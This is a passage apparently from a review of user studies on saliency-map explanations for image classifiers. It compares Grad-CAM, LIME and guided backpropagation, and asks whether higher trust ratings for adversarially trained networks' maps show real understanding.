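| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Share of saliency inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Users did best with Grad-CAM, although guided backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven scores. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but its predictions about single photographs were significantly better only than the LIME group's. Part of the advantage may come from the display, since the photograph was clearly visible only under the Grad-CAM maps. Trust and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so they did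 not show which maps helped.

It is unclear whether any of the maps helped, because no group worked without them. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. An error rate of 37% is worse than that, though better than tossing a coin.

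Kares and colleagues also examined whether people estimated accuracy better for classes on which the maps scored better. Among the faithfulness scores, better deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups, but better insertion and monotonicity scores each went with significantly worse estimates in one group. A larger share of saliency inside the object's box also went with better estimates in two groups. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, an extra tenth of the saliency inside the box went with an error 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller.

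The result for the box is the best evidence here that plausible maps are useful, but it is modest. Guided backpropagation had the largest share inside the box and Grad-CAM the smallest, so the score did not identify the method that served users best. Kares and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which such scores did not predict how well people performed. The associations rest on only 12 classes. If the network was both more accurate and easier to judge on classes with large, clear objects, the box score and the users' estimates would improve together without the maps causing it.

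### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the explanation method fixed and varied the network. They trained one network normally, one on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), and one with adversarial training and a layer that blurs its internal activations. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for ten pictures of clothes and ten small photographs. Each student saw 60 maps from the three networks without knowing which network produced each map.

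The students rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows these ratings alongside each network's accuracy on ordinary images and its score on ROAD, a removal test where higher is better. Where two numbers are given, the first is for clothes and the second is for small photographs.

| Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
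|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| ROAD | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% / 90.9% | 79.9% / 80.5% | 80.3% / 80.8% |

The third network's maps received the best ratings and the best removal scores, but the two measures improved by very different amounts. The sufficiency rating rose by 1.25 points on a five-point scale, while the ROAD removal score rose by 0.01 on clothes and 0.04 on photographs. On clothes, adversarial training alone raised trust by a wide margin overall, while ROAD fell slightly. Students explained their choices with remarks such as "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility.

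The students also put more trust in classifications by the adversarially trained networks, which were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. These networks resist deliberate attacks far better, but the students saw no attacks and couldn't judge this from the maps. Bhusal and colleagues present the ratings as evidence of perceived quality, and they are good evidence of that, but they can't show that the trust was deserved.

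The same students could have predicted how the network would classify edited images. Given a map that highlights the sleeves of a coat, they would say whether the network would still classify the image as a coat if the sleeves were replaced with those of a shirt. Comparing their predictions with the network's outputs would show whether the maps they found clearer also helped them understand the network better.
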